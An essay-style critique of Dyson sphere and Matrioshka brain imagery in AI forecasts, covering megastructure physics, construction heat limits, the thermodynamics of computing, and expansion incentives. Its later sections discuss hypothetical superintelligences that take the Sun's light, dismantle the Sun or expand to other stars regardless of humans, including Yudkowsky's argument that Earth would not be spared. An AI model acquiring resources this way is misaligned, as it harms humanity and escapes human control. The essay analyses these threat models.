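# Critiques of Dyson sphere and Matrioshka brain imagery in forecasts of superintelligence

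## Dyson spheres, Matrioshka brains and their use in AI forecasts

A Dyson sphere is any collection of artificial material around a star that captures much of the star's light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in 1960. Science fiction usually shows a Dyson shell, a rigid and continuous wall around the star, while astronomers more often mean a Dyson swarm, a group of many separate objects, each on its own orbit. A Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a proposed computer on the same scale, made of nested layers of machinery around a star, each running on the heat given off by the layer inside it. Nobody has built any of these, and astronomers' searches have found no convincing example.

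Both structures now appear regularly in forecasts about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dyson was telling astronomers where to point their telescopes, but forecasters mean other things by the structures, which differ considerably from one forecaster to another.

### A suggestion to astronomers

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for radio signals from other civilisations, which works only if those civilisations are transmitting. Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), pointed to waste heat, the energy that a machine must shed after using it. A large civilisation would give off waste heat whether or not it was trying to communicate. In space, with no air or water to carry it away, this heat can leave only as radiation. A structure that absorbs all of a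 star's light must therefore radiate the same total power, or it will keep getting hotter. Because its surface is far cooler than the star's, it radiates in the infrared.

Dyson worked through the figures for our own solar system to show that the idea was not absurd. He reasoned that matter and energy limit a technical species, and that our system could supply at most the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun. That output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some twenty trillion times the rate at which humanity used energy in 2013. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply population and industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass would form a layer two or three metres thick if spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Dyson thought this was enough to live on and to hold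 the machinery for using the sunlight. The outer surface would be at 200 to 300 kelvin (roughly between an Antarctic winter and a summer's day) and would radiate at wavelengths around 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere lets that band through, so astronomers could start looking with the telescopes they already had.

Dyson declined to predict anything about our own future, writing only that "this is what may have happened in other systems". He was bolder about aliens, expecting any intelligent species to occupy an artificial biosphere completely surrounding its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. People who cite him for the view that advanced civilisations end up enclosing their stars therefore have a basis for doing so. But his reasoning was Malthusian. He expected population and industry to grow over millennia until they met a limit, and his argument did not involve machine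 intelligence.

Readers misunderstood the proposal almost at once. Robert Bradbury, in *HISTORY: Dyson Shells* (1999), blamed a *Science News* reporter who described the structure as a "ball", and added that Dyson had carefully avoided the word "sphere". Dyson did avoid the word, but his 1960 paper mentions a "spherical shell". Several people wrote to *Science* to object that such a structure could not stand. According to a review by the astronomer Jason Wright (2020), Dyson agreed that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and said he had imagined a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". A rigid shell would also drift off centre, since the star's gravity exerts no net pull on it. In the same reply, Dyson added that the infrared glow would not depend on how or why anyone had built the swarm, and that finding such a glow would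 not by itself show that astronomers had found intelligence.

Freeman Dyson's own comments differ on how seriously he took the idea. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he blamed his phrase "artificial biosphere" for the science-fiction version and complained about the name "Dyson sphere", but said the idea was good. Ten years later he told *Slate* that it had been "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

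### Bradbury's nested computer

Bradbury, a futurist and technology writer who died in 2011, replaced the inhabitants of Dyson's biosphere with computers. In his 1999 history, he remarked that one objection to enclosing a star, the shortage of material for worlds with comfortable gravity, no longer applies if the orbits hold computing machinery instead of humans. The encyclopedia entry *Robert J. Bradbury* traces his Matrioshka brain to discussions of planet-sized computers, called "Jupiter brains", in late 1997. By July 1999 he had a long manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*. That December, replying to an admirer on a mailing list, he described it as more a "collection of notes" than a formal presentation.

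The design starts from a 1961 result by Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value, say 0, whatever it held before. This reduces two possible states to one, so disorder in the surroundings must increase, and it does so as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, a figure that Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives in older units. The minimum is proportional to temperature, so at 30 kelvin the same joule is enough for ten times as many.

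The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for computing as such. A computer that never erased information could in principle use almost no energy, and engineers have worked on such "reversible" designs for decades. Bradbury explained this to the mailing list on 2 December 1999 but linked it to the wrong set of physical limits. His correction, *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), directed readers to Landauer's paper. For a machine that does erase information, the minimum energy per erasure is lower at colder temperatures.

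A single cold layer would have to be very large, because cold surfaces radiate heat poorly. The power that a square metre radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature requires sixteen times the area to shed the same heat, or a sphere of four times the radius. A layer at the Earth's distance from the Sun that absorbed all the sunlight would settle at about 390 kelvin, hotter than boiling water. To run at 30 kelvin, it would have to be about 170 times as far from the Sun, more than five times the distance of Neptune.

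Bradbury proposed keeping the hot layer and reusing its heat. In the standard design, as he described it on the list, each layer radiates only outward, and its waste heat powers the next layer out. Heat can do work only as it flows from something hotter to something colder, so each successive layer must run cooler than the last and needs more radiating surface. It can also perform more bit erasures per joule it uses. The sequence has to stop slightly above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space at about 2.7 kelvin, because nothing can shed heat into surroundings as warm as itself.

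That is the whole rationale for nesting, and it is appealing, but Wright later calculated that nesting brings little or no advantage. Bradbury's correspondent also pointed out that signals cannot travel faster than light, so a larger brain thinks more slowly as a whole. Bradbury agreed that increasing the brain's size brings diminishing returns.

Astronomers have since taken up the idea of Dyson spheres as computers too. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on searching for such structures around black holes, connects the idea with the "ultra-intelligence" that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about in the 1960s.

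### What AI forecasters use the imagery for

Forecasters often use a star-sized structure to indicate how powerful they expect technology to become soon. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and its risks, observed in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people's views on AI risk track how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. Naming a technology far beyond today's is a quick way to convey how much speedup you expect. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to arrive, within a year or two, at "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". JS Denain and Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, add Dyson swarms to the list when they describe this style of forecast, and complain that hardly anyone works out how hard such things would be to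 develop. In a 2026 post on automation milestones, Cotra writes that humans will eventually be "worse than useless" at any goal in the physical world, and there she uses terraforming a planet as her example. Her argument would be the same with either example, which suggests that she isn't forecasting the engineering of any particular megastructure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an "industrial explosion" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Once AI and dexterous robots can replace nearly all human labour, factories can build more factories without waiting for workers, and judging by current construction speeds, output might double every few years or even every few months. They use estimates of available sunlight to show that a lack of energy would not stop this growth early. Covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts with collectors would raise humanity's energy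 use a hundredfold. Solar farms in space that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turned a tenth of that into useful work, would raise it more than a billionfold. Such farms would be a very thin Dyson swarm, though MacAskill and Moorhouse don't use the term or give a date for it. The estimate covers only how much energy is available, and leaves open whether anyone would expand that far.

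Other writers use the enclosed Sun to illustrate how much an AI would want. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would take all of the sunlight and leave none for the Earth. Cotra makes a milder, related claim in a January 2026 post in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She proposes watching for the first "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. To keep growing, it would have to keep finding new sources of power and raw materials until it reached physical limits, and in a footnote she expects that to involve colonising space. She doesn't mention a Dyson sphere, and her definition covers only what the population could do. Such a population might stop well short of physical limits, so a reader who pictures it filling the solar system has added a motive that the definition doesn't contain.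 Readers can easily make this mistake because "could keep growing" and "would keep growing" call up the same image.

The remaining use is to estimate an upper limit on future computing power from the Sun's output. With 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, machinery working at the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin could perform roughly 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second. *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) treats the Matrioshka brain this way, as the point where exponential growth in computing "could potentially culminate", with a power supply of about 10²⁶ watts, and cites estimates that put its arrival around the year 2250. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) similarly defines a "Dyson Limit" for energy, the moment when demand equals the Sun's total output, after which further growth requires other stars.

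Dates of this kind come from a simple formula. If demand starts at D and grows at a steady rate r, it reaches the Sun's output L after ln(L/D)/r years. With L twenty trillion times D, the logarithm is about 31. Demand would take about 3,000 years to reach L at 1 per cent growth a year, much as Dyson said, and a little over 200 years at 14 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate, because the formula contains only the logarithm of L. Making L ten times higher would add just 16 years to the faster schedule.

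### Four claims behind the picture

A writer can treat the Sun as an upper limit without claiming that anyone will reach it. But a forecast that an advanced AI will enclose the Sun within years or decades depends on four separate claims, and someone could accept any of the first three and still reject the next.

1. Building the structure is possible. Known physics has to allow something that captures a large share of a star's light, stays in place and gets rid of its heat, and the solar system has to contain enough suitable material.
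2. Building it soon is possible. This covers the time for inventing the machinery as well as for mining, manufacturing and launching it, and it is the claim closest to what Cotra, MacAskill and Moorhouse are discussing.
3. The structure is worth building. The extra energy or computing must repay the cost and the wait, compared with whatever else the builder could do with the same matter, including building something far smaller.
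4. An advanced AI would want it. Being able to use a star's whole output is one thing, and having goals that call for it is another. Yudkowsky's argument stands or falls here.

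## Whether the structures could be built, and how fast

Whether anyone could build a Dyson sphere depends mostly on its design. A rigid shell around the Sun has problems that better materials probably can't fix. A Dyson swarm avoids those problems but leaves more practical questions open: how to keep its parts from colliding, where to get the material, and how to shed the heat that construction produces. The answers also affect how long the work would take.

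### Why a solid shell fails

Wright's 2020 review describes three ways the shell could fail, starting with drift. If the shell is off-centre, the star pulls harder on the nearer side, but there is more shell on the farther side, and in a perfect sphere the two pulls cancel exactly. A small push can therefore eventually carry the shell into the star. An imperfect shell is less stable, because the star pulls harder on a heavy patch as it gets closer.

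Light pushes on whatever absorbs it, but sunlight would not re-centre a drifting shell. A star shines equally in all directions, so its light carries no net momentum, and a closed shell that absorbs all of the light gains none, whatever the shell's shape. A 2018 calculation by Osmanov and Berezhiani showed the light re-centring the shell, but Wright found that the calculation was wrong and reports that Osmanov agreed. Engines could hold the shell in place for a while by throwing off some of its mass. But Wright estimates that a shell with the mass of Jupiter, disturbed by a Jupiter-sized planet one Earth–Sun distance away, would use up its mass in about 200 years, even with the Sun's whole output driving the engines. That lifetime grows with the fourth power of the planet's distance, so clearing away the planets first would greatly reduce the problem.

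The remaining failure is mechanical. A shell can't hold itself up by orbiting (even a spinning one gets no support at its poles), so each piece has to press against its neighbours, like the stones in a dome. The stress in the wall is

stress = GMρ / (2R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the star, ρ the density of the material and R the radius of the shell. Thickness doesn't appear, because a thicker wall weighs more in exact proportion to the extra material carrying the load. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, GM/(2R) is about 4.4 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram. Steel, at 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre, would be under about 3,500 gigapascals. Very strong steels fail at 2 or 3.

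The shell would buckle long before the stress crushed it, as an empty drinks can does. Wright calculates that a wall 10 metres thick, with the density of water, would need a stiffness of about 10¹³ gigapascals. That is a billion times the stiffness of carbyne, a form of carbon that Wright gives as the strongest known material. A thicker, less dense wall would also fail. At 100 kilometres thick and a tenth of water's density, it would weigh more than the Sun and buckle under its own gravity. An extremely thin shell would avoid the stress, because at about 0.8 grams per square metre, comparable to the thinnest gold leaf, the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's pull. The shell could still drift, however.

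*Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, by the engineer McInnes (2025), shows that a shell can be stable around the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. The body inside exerts no net pull on the shell, but the body outside does, and the shell can orbit in step with the body it encloses. Small displacements then stay small if the enclosed body has less than a ninth of the pair's total mass. A shell around the larger body is always unstable, so this arrangement would not work for a shell around the Sun with Jupiter as the second body.

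McInnes treats the strength of materials separately from the stability calculation. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, falls short of the required strength for its density by a factor of about eight, and steel falls much further short. But the graphene figure is for tensile strength, and the shell would be under compression, so it could buckle. McInnes speculates that sensors and actuators could suppress the buckling, since a signal crosses the shell much faster than a deformation does. This might be possible in principle, but a swarm needs none of it, so there seems to be little reason to build a shell.

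All of these objections apply to the shell of science fiction, not to the swarm that Dyson said he had meant. Critics who dismiss forecasts about superintelligence because shells buckle are answering a claim that few forecasters make.

### Keeping a swarm from destroying itself

The objects in a swarm don't have to bear each other's weight, but they can collide. The astrophysicist Lacki (2025) studied these collisions in *Ground to Dust*. Each one throws out fragments fast enough to damage other objects, which then break up and produce more fragments, until the whole swarm is dust. Engineers already worry about a smaller version of this among satellites in Earth orbit.

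For a swarm spread through a thick region on randomly tilted orbits, the time before a typical object is hit is roughly

collision time = orbital period / (2πF)

where F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. A full swarm at the Earth's distance has F = 1 and a period of one year, so the answer is about two months. The cascade itself is much faster. Lacki's simulations put it at a little over two days for objects slightly tougher than today's satellites. They orbit at 30 kilometres per second, whereas a collision at about 0.3 is enough to shatter them. Exotic materials wouldn't remove the problem either. Lacki estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts much above 11 kilometres per second.

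Lacki's more sensible alternative to random orbits uses circular orbits of gradually increasing size, each tilted slightly more than the last, so that none of them cross and neighbours move in nearly the same direction. These orbits still change over time, because the planets and the swarm's own mass pull on them and uneven heating by sunlight gives each object a slightly different push. At the Earth's distance, collisions turn destructive once an orbit is only about 1 per cent out of round. Without upkeep, Lacki expects most swarms around stars to be gone within a few million years. A later paper, *Dust to Dust* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about swarms whose parts can no longer steer or repair themselves.

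Lacki considers the reply that the objects could be steered. An object can adjust its orbit by tilting to reflect sunlight in a chosen direction and using the recoil. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, this can change the velocity of an object with the same mass per unit area as a metre-deep layer of water by up to 0.14 kilometres per second every thousand years. Correcting a 1 per cent distortion in the orbit takes about 0.3 kilometres per second, and such distortions take tens of thousands of years to build up. Thin collectors would get hundreds of times more push for their weight. Objects could also use tethers to catch each other during near misses and fling themselves apart without using fuel.

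The cascade is therefore a serious problem for astronomers hoping to find the relics of dead civilisations, but a much smaller one for an AI still running its own swarm. The swarm would need permanent traffic control, and if its orbits were packed so tightly that they crossed, the builder would be relying on the steering never to fail for long. Lacki also mentions the harsher option of removing the planets that disturb the orbits. Taking the Earth apart would require as much energy as the Sun puts out in a few days.

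### Finding the material

A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Covering it one centimetre deep with material twice as dense as water would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Dyson used Jupiter's mass in his calculation, but Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which make poor building material. Mercury is made of rock and iron and is close to the Sun. Spread over the same sphere, all of Mercury comes to about 1.2 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron 0.15 millimetres thick, which is more than enough for mirrors but too little for Dyson's habitats.

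The best-known plan for building a Dyson sphere is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper mainly about colonising other galaxies. Their method is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether and how a future technology could be built. They note that showing a machine is compatible with physics is easy, but estimating "when, how and if" anyone could build it is much subtler. To make that estimate, they assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task they can perform.

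Armstrong and Sandberg put the swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where there is less area to cover than farther out. Half of Mercury's mass would then provide 3.9 kilograms of collector per square metre. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use the power to mine material and launch it, factories turn half of it into collectors, and the collectors send power back to Mercury to launch more. A third of the sunlight ends up as usable power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit.

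Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules. On these figures, a square kilometre of panels in full sunlight collects enough energy in five years to lift the material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Six of these five-year rounds would be enough to enclose the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four years.

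An early objection was that a Dyson sphere would take too long to recover the energy used to build it. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation by the *Forbes* writer Alex Knapp, made with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, that recovering the energy spent on dismantling Mercury would take 174 years. This seems wrong for a full swarm. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun puts out in under an hour and a half. Recovery would take 174 years only if the collectors delivered about a millionth of the Sun's output.

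### The heat of construction

A better objection concerns the heat that all that power would produce. Armstrong and Sandberg raise the problem of cooling Mercury's core as machines dig down to it, but they don't calculate how hot the work itself would make the surface. We can make a rough estimate if we assume that only 1 per cent of the lifting energy turns into heat at the surface, spread evenly over 31 years.

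- The heat is 1.8 × 10²⁸ joules. Over 9.8 × 10⁸ seconds, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ watts.
- Mercury's surface area is 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, so each square metre has to lose about 245,000 watts.
- A surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives T ≈ 1,400 kelvin.

Some rocks melt at that temperature, and 1 per cent is an optimistic assumption. If the same heat were released over the final four years, when most of the lifting happens, the temperature would be about 2,400 kelvin, well above the melting point of iron. Lifting also gets only a tenth of the power in Armstrong and Sandberg's budget. If the other nine tenths all became heat on Mercury, the surface would average about 7,900 kelvin over the 31 years, hotter than the surface of the Sun. But factories in orbit could do much of the processing, which would keep some of that heat off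 Mercury.

The blogger thequantummilkman reached a similar conclusion in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* by estimating how much power the launch machinery could handle without melting. The most heat-resistant known solid melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If each joule of lifting work produces a joule of waste heat, a surface held at 4,000 kelvin can shed heat fast enough to disassemble Mercury in about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin it takes about 850 years, and at 1,000 kelvin nearly 14,000. The blogger concludes that the heat limit adds decades to millennia to the 31 years.

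More intelligence doesn't change how much heat a surface radiates, so this constrains any builder, but a clever one can change the plan. One option is to go slower, though at the 1 per cent rate, getting from 1,400 kelvin down to 700 would stretch the schedule sixteenfold, to about 500 years. Another workaround that thequantummilkman considers is to throw material a few hundred metres above the ground, where passing satellites scoop it up. Much of the heat then ends up in the satellites, which can radiate it elsewhere.

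Using less material looks much more promising. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the collectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held in place by struts. Iron film that thin weighs about 8 grams per square metre. If the finished collectors weighed 40 grams per square metre, the builder would need only about 1 per cent of Mercury, taken from the outside, and about a sixtieth of the energy. At the 1 per cent heating rate, Mercury's surface would then stay below 600 kelvin on the original schedule, even with heating from ordinary sunlight.

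Such a swarm might not need material from Mercury. The asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, but that would still supply nearly 60 grams for every square metre of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Many small bodies are also far easier to keep cool than one large one, because the energy needed to take a body apart grows with the fifth power of its radius, as thequantummilkman notes, while its radiating surface grows only with the square. However, sunlight is weaker in the belt, and the machinery would have to be spread across an enormous region. The heat objection is therefore strong against dismantling a whole planet in 31 years but fairly weak against a thin swarm. It also undercuts Armstrong and Sandberg's remark that the details hardly matter once the feedback loop works, because the weight of a collector matters a great deal.

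### How long before anyone could start

The 31 years start only once the self-copying mines, factories and launchers exist. Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicating machines to become available "over the next few millennia". That assumption was safe for their purpose but is useless for forecasting the 2030s. Forecasters who expect a Dyson swarm within years of superintelligence are claiming that AI would cut the time needed to develop these machines to almost nothing.

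Denain and Ho complained of this gap in their July 2026 essay for Epoch AI. They find it quite plausible that automating AI research would produce AIs far beyond today's human experts, but they doubt that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back every other technology. Their remedy, in effect exploratory engineering with a specified workforce, is to define one technology concretely, state some assumptions about the AIs (how many there are, how fast they run, what machinery they control), and estimate how long those AIs would need.

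They answer three objections. One is that people have already done this work, and they reply that most existing work measures something else. Economists model GDP growth, which is little help in predicting when a particular machine will arrive. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but may not apply to factories.

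Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. In response, Denain and Ho cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. They also cite Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early with communications satellites. They admit that they chose successes. Both men also showed that something could be done, so their successes are weak evidence that anyone can predict when. The third step of Denain and Ho's procedure requires estimating a length of time, so the examples support it less well than the first two steps.

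Finally, Denain and Ho consider the worry that nobody can model a superintelligence. They suggest modeling weaker AIs instead. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs failed, smarter ones might still succeed. Denain and Ho accept this, and say that a negative result would at least show what people are disagreeing about.

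The one public example they can think of is Damon Binder's work on energy production after human-level AI. Binder designs a deliberately minimal solar power system, assumes an economy with abundant robot labour to build it, and finds that the system could double in size on a timescale of weeks. This result depends heavily on the labour assumption, which presupposes that capable robots already exist in large numbers.

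If that rate of one doubling a month held throughout, going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings, or less than four years, and even the boldest forecasts would look reasonable. But all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would cover only about the first 13 doublings. The other 31 would have to happen in space, where the same machinery must also mine, launch and stay cool. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan implies one doubling roughly every six months. That pace depends heavily on their assumption that each batch of material takes five years to process, which they made without designing the factories.

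## What a bigger structure gains, and what nearby resources are worth

A builder able to enclose the Sun would still have to choose the sphere's size. If the sphere is for computing, physics narrows the choice a lot, because the sphere's size fixes its temperature, which limits how much it can compute. Past a certain point, making the sphere bigger adds surprisingly little computation.

### How much one sphere can compute

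Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derived the limit by balancing the energy and then the entropy (roughly, disorder) that flow through a sphere. A star of radius R* and surface temperature T* radiates 4πR*²σT*⁴ watts, where σ is the same constant as in the estimate for Mercury's surface. A sphere of radius R radiates 4πR²σT⁴. Since the sphere must radiate all that it absorbs, the two are equal, which gives

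T = T* (R*/R)^(1/2)

The sphere's radius determines its temperature. The Sun's surface is at about 5,770 kelvin, so a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at 394 kelvin.

Erasing a bit creates at least k ln 2 of entropy, and the sphere has to get rid of this along with its heat. Radiation of power L and temperature T carries entropy at the rate (4/3)L/T. Sunlight therefore brings in (4/3)L/T*, while the sphere's cooler glow carries off the larger amount (4/3)L/T. The difference is the most that the computers can add. Dividing it by k ln 2 gives the maximum number of erasures per second:

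r = (4/3) (L / (kT ln 2)) (1 − T/T*)

The last bracket is the fraction of the sunlight that a perfect engine could turn into useful work.

At the Earth's distance, r is about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. At four times that distance, the temperature halves to 197 kelvin and r roughly doubles to 2.6 × 10⁴⁷, but a sphere of the same thickness needs sixteen times the mass. Doubling the mass adds only about 19 per cent to r. A sphere large enough to cool to 30 kelvin would do about fourteen times the computing of the first sphere with nearly 30,000 times the mass.

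Extra material brings even smaller returns for activities measured by the energy they use, such as running habitats. A sphere at 300 kelvin around a star at 6,000 kelvin could already turn 1 − 300/6,000, or 95 per cent, of the starlight into useful work, so extra material could add at most 5 percentage points.

A builder with too little material to catch all the light should put the material close to the star, where the light is strongest. By the same formula, moving collectors from the Earth's distance to a quarter of that distance would let them do about seven times as much computing, if they could run at nearly 800 kelvin. Wright concludes that Dyson spheres are more likely to be small and hot than huge and cold.

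Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, accepts the arithmetic but questions which resource would be scarce. A small, hot sphere gets the most computing from each kilogram, while a large, cold one gets the most from each joule, which might matter more to a very long-lived civilisation. The cold design needn't require a prohibitive mass. With film weighing 5 grams per square metre, machinery at 12 kelvin could handle humanity's present energy use with about a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet, though the Sun's whole output would require about 0.4 Jupiter masses. Garrett proposes a sparse halo far from the star that would take so little light that the star would look normal, so even this defence of cold computing doesn't lead to an enclosed Sun. A fast-growing AI would presumably run short of finished collectors long before it ran short of sunlight, which favours a small, hot structure, at least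 at first.

### What nesting adds

Two nested shells perform no more erasures than the outer shell would alone, although Bradbury's Matrioshka brain was supposed to improve on a single sphere by using the same energy several times. Suppose a builder puts one shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun and another four times as far out. The inner shell performs 1.26 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, as before. The outer shell receives the same power, but as radiation at 394 kelvin instead of sunlight at 5,770, so its last bracket is 1 − 197/394, or one half, and it performs 1.36 × 10⁴⁷. The total is 2.62 × 10⁴⁷, which the outer shell would also achieve without the inner one.

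This result holds for other numbers too, because the total depends on how much entropy the radiation gains between the star's surface and the outermost shell. An inner shell only changes where some of that gain happens. Since every shell needs its own navigation and upkeep, Wright concludes that the builder should leave out the inner ones. With imperfect engines, inner shells can even reduce the total.

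Nesting does help with work other than computing at the Landauer limit. For example, a cooler shell can run habitats on the waste heat of a hotter one. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could together do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell would always do less than the star's output. Nesting also helps computers that use a fixed amount of energy per operation at any temperature.

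That exception may cover all of today's machines. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), current logic gates typically give off about 100,000 times the Landauer minimum. But a builder with such wasteful computers would do better to improve the chips than to add shells. Better chips could multiply the computing by up to 100,000, while Wright finds that even an infinite number of shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin would yield only about 5.4 times the star's output in work. This is a problem for Bradbury's design, because nesting doesn't help the computers that are efficient enough to benefit from colder layers.

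### Reversible computing and the case for waiting

A computer that hardly erases anything needs much less sunlight. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes one such machine, which stores all its intermediate results, writes out the answer, and then runs every step backwards to its starting state. In principle, only the input and output use energy. But hardware makes errors, and correcting them permanently means erasing bits, so even these machines must release some entropy. They would use far less energy per calculation but more memory, which makes matter more valuable relative to light.

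In the same paper, Sandberg and colleagues argue that an advanced civilisation should put off most of its computing, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the universe expands and the cosmic background radiation cools. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature should level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a stored joule could then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can now. They suggest that alien civilisations may have claimed their resources early and then gone dormant, which would explain why we don't see them. An AI that reasoned this way wouldn't fill the solar system with running computers in the near future.

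In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that a civilisation can erase bits without dumping entropy into the sky, because the universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure and push the entropy into the cold object. Each bit erased uses up one bit of order, however warm the sky is. Waiting helps only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to the same temperature. Until then, they argue, it has an incentive to take control of as much as possible.

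Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, though they admit that their model of the background radiation is crude. Their argument only partly supports Dyson spheres, because a sphere that radiates its waste heat into space dumps entropy into the sky at today's temperature, the one thing they agree is wasteful. The best defence of building one is that the Sun will go on shining whether or not anyone collects the light. The two sides disagree about when to use resources, but neither gives a reason to leave them unclaimed.

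### Signal delay

Signals also take longer to cross a bigger sphere. Light needs about 17 minutes to cross one at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Doubling the computing rate requires a sphere four times as wide, which quadruples the delay to over an hour. Light would need about six days to cross Garrett's halo at 12 kelvin.

*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* puts typical signal delays at about 10 minutes around a Sun-like star, and at days to years around giant black holes. Its participants thought delay might matter more than power in determining whether such a system works as one mind or as a loose federation. A processor taking a billion steps per second would take about two trillion steps while waiting for a reply from the far side of a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It therefore makes more sense for each neighbourhood to work mostly on its own and share results occasionally.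 For very large amounts of data, shipping the storage devices could even be quicker than transmitting their contents.

The report doesn't rule out a single mind. A builder could give up some power to keep the computers close together, and perhaps a mind could grow without limit if its organisation adapted to the delays. The travel times are certain, but their implications for minds are much more speculative. Slow communication makes it hard for the parts to think through a problem together, but they could still share a goal. A million copies of one program could pursue the same goal for years without communicating. So the image of one enormous brain is probably misleading, but that is little reason to worry less about what the swarm would do.

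### Why poor returns may not stop expansion

The diminishing returns apply to adding material around a star whose light the builder already uses. Wright finds little gain per gram once a swarm uses about 10 per cent of the starlight. Below that level, each new collector catches light that would otherwise be wasted, so there is no physical reason to stop at a few solar farms.

Wright's result also gives no reason to stop at one star. Using sixteen times the mass around the Sun doubles the computing, while dividing that mass among sixteen Sun-like stars would multiply it by sixteen. Sandberg and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier work, expect each new star to need only a small, brief investment of resources. Wright's result is therefore a strong objection to the giant Matrioshka brain but a weak one to the idea that an AI would keep expanding. If anything, it would give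 an AI that wanted ever more computing a reason to expand to other stars sooner.

Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) goes further and treats the Sun mainly as a source of matter. Taylor argues that an advanced AI would need mass and energy to build computers much more than it would need power to run them, and that the Sun holds nearly all the mass within four light-years. Taylor expects AI to turn at least half of the Sun into machinery within 10,000 years. Overcoming the Sun's gravity would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 20 million years. To finish in that time, the machinery would have to handle at least a thousand times the Sun's present output. Fusing some of the hydrogen could in principle supply the energy, but getting rid of the waste heat looks much harder. A builder with Taylor's priorities would use a Dyson sphere at most as a temporary source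 of power.

### The price of leaving the Earth its sunlight

The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people who want AI development to go faster conclude that a superintelligence would leave us alone, because the solar system has so many other resources.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) answers by comparing Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault can easily afford to send you $77, but he won't unless he wants to. One reader objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so someone who counted on him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But Arnault chose which causes to support. Yudkowsky argues that the size of a fortune is almost no reason to expect its owner to share it, and on that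 narrow point he seems clearly right. Whether an AI might care slightly about people is a separate question.

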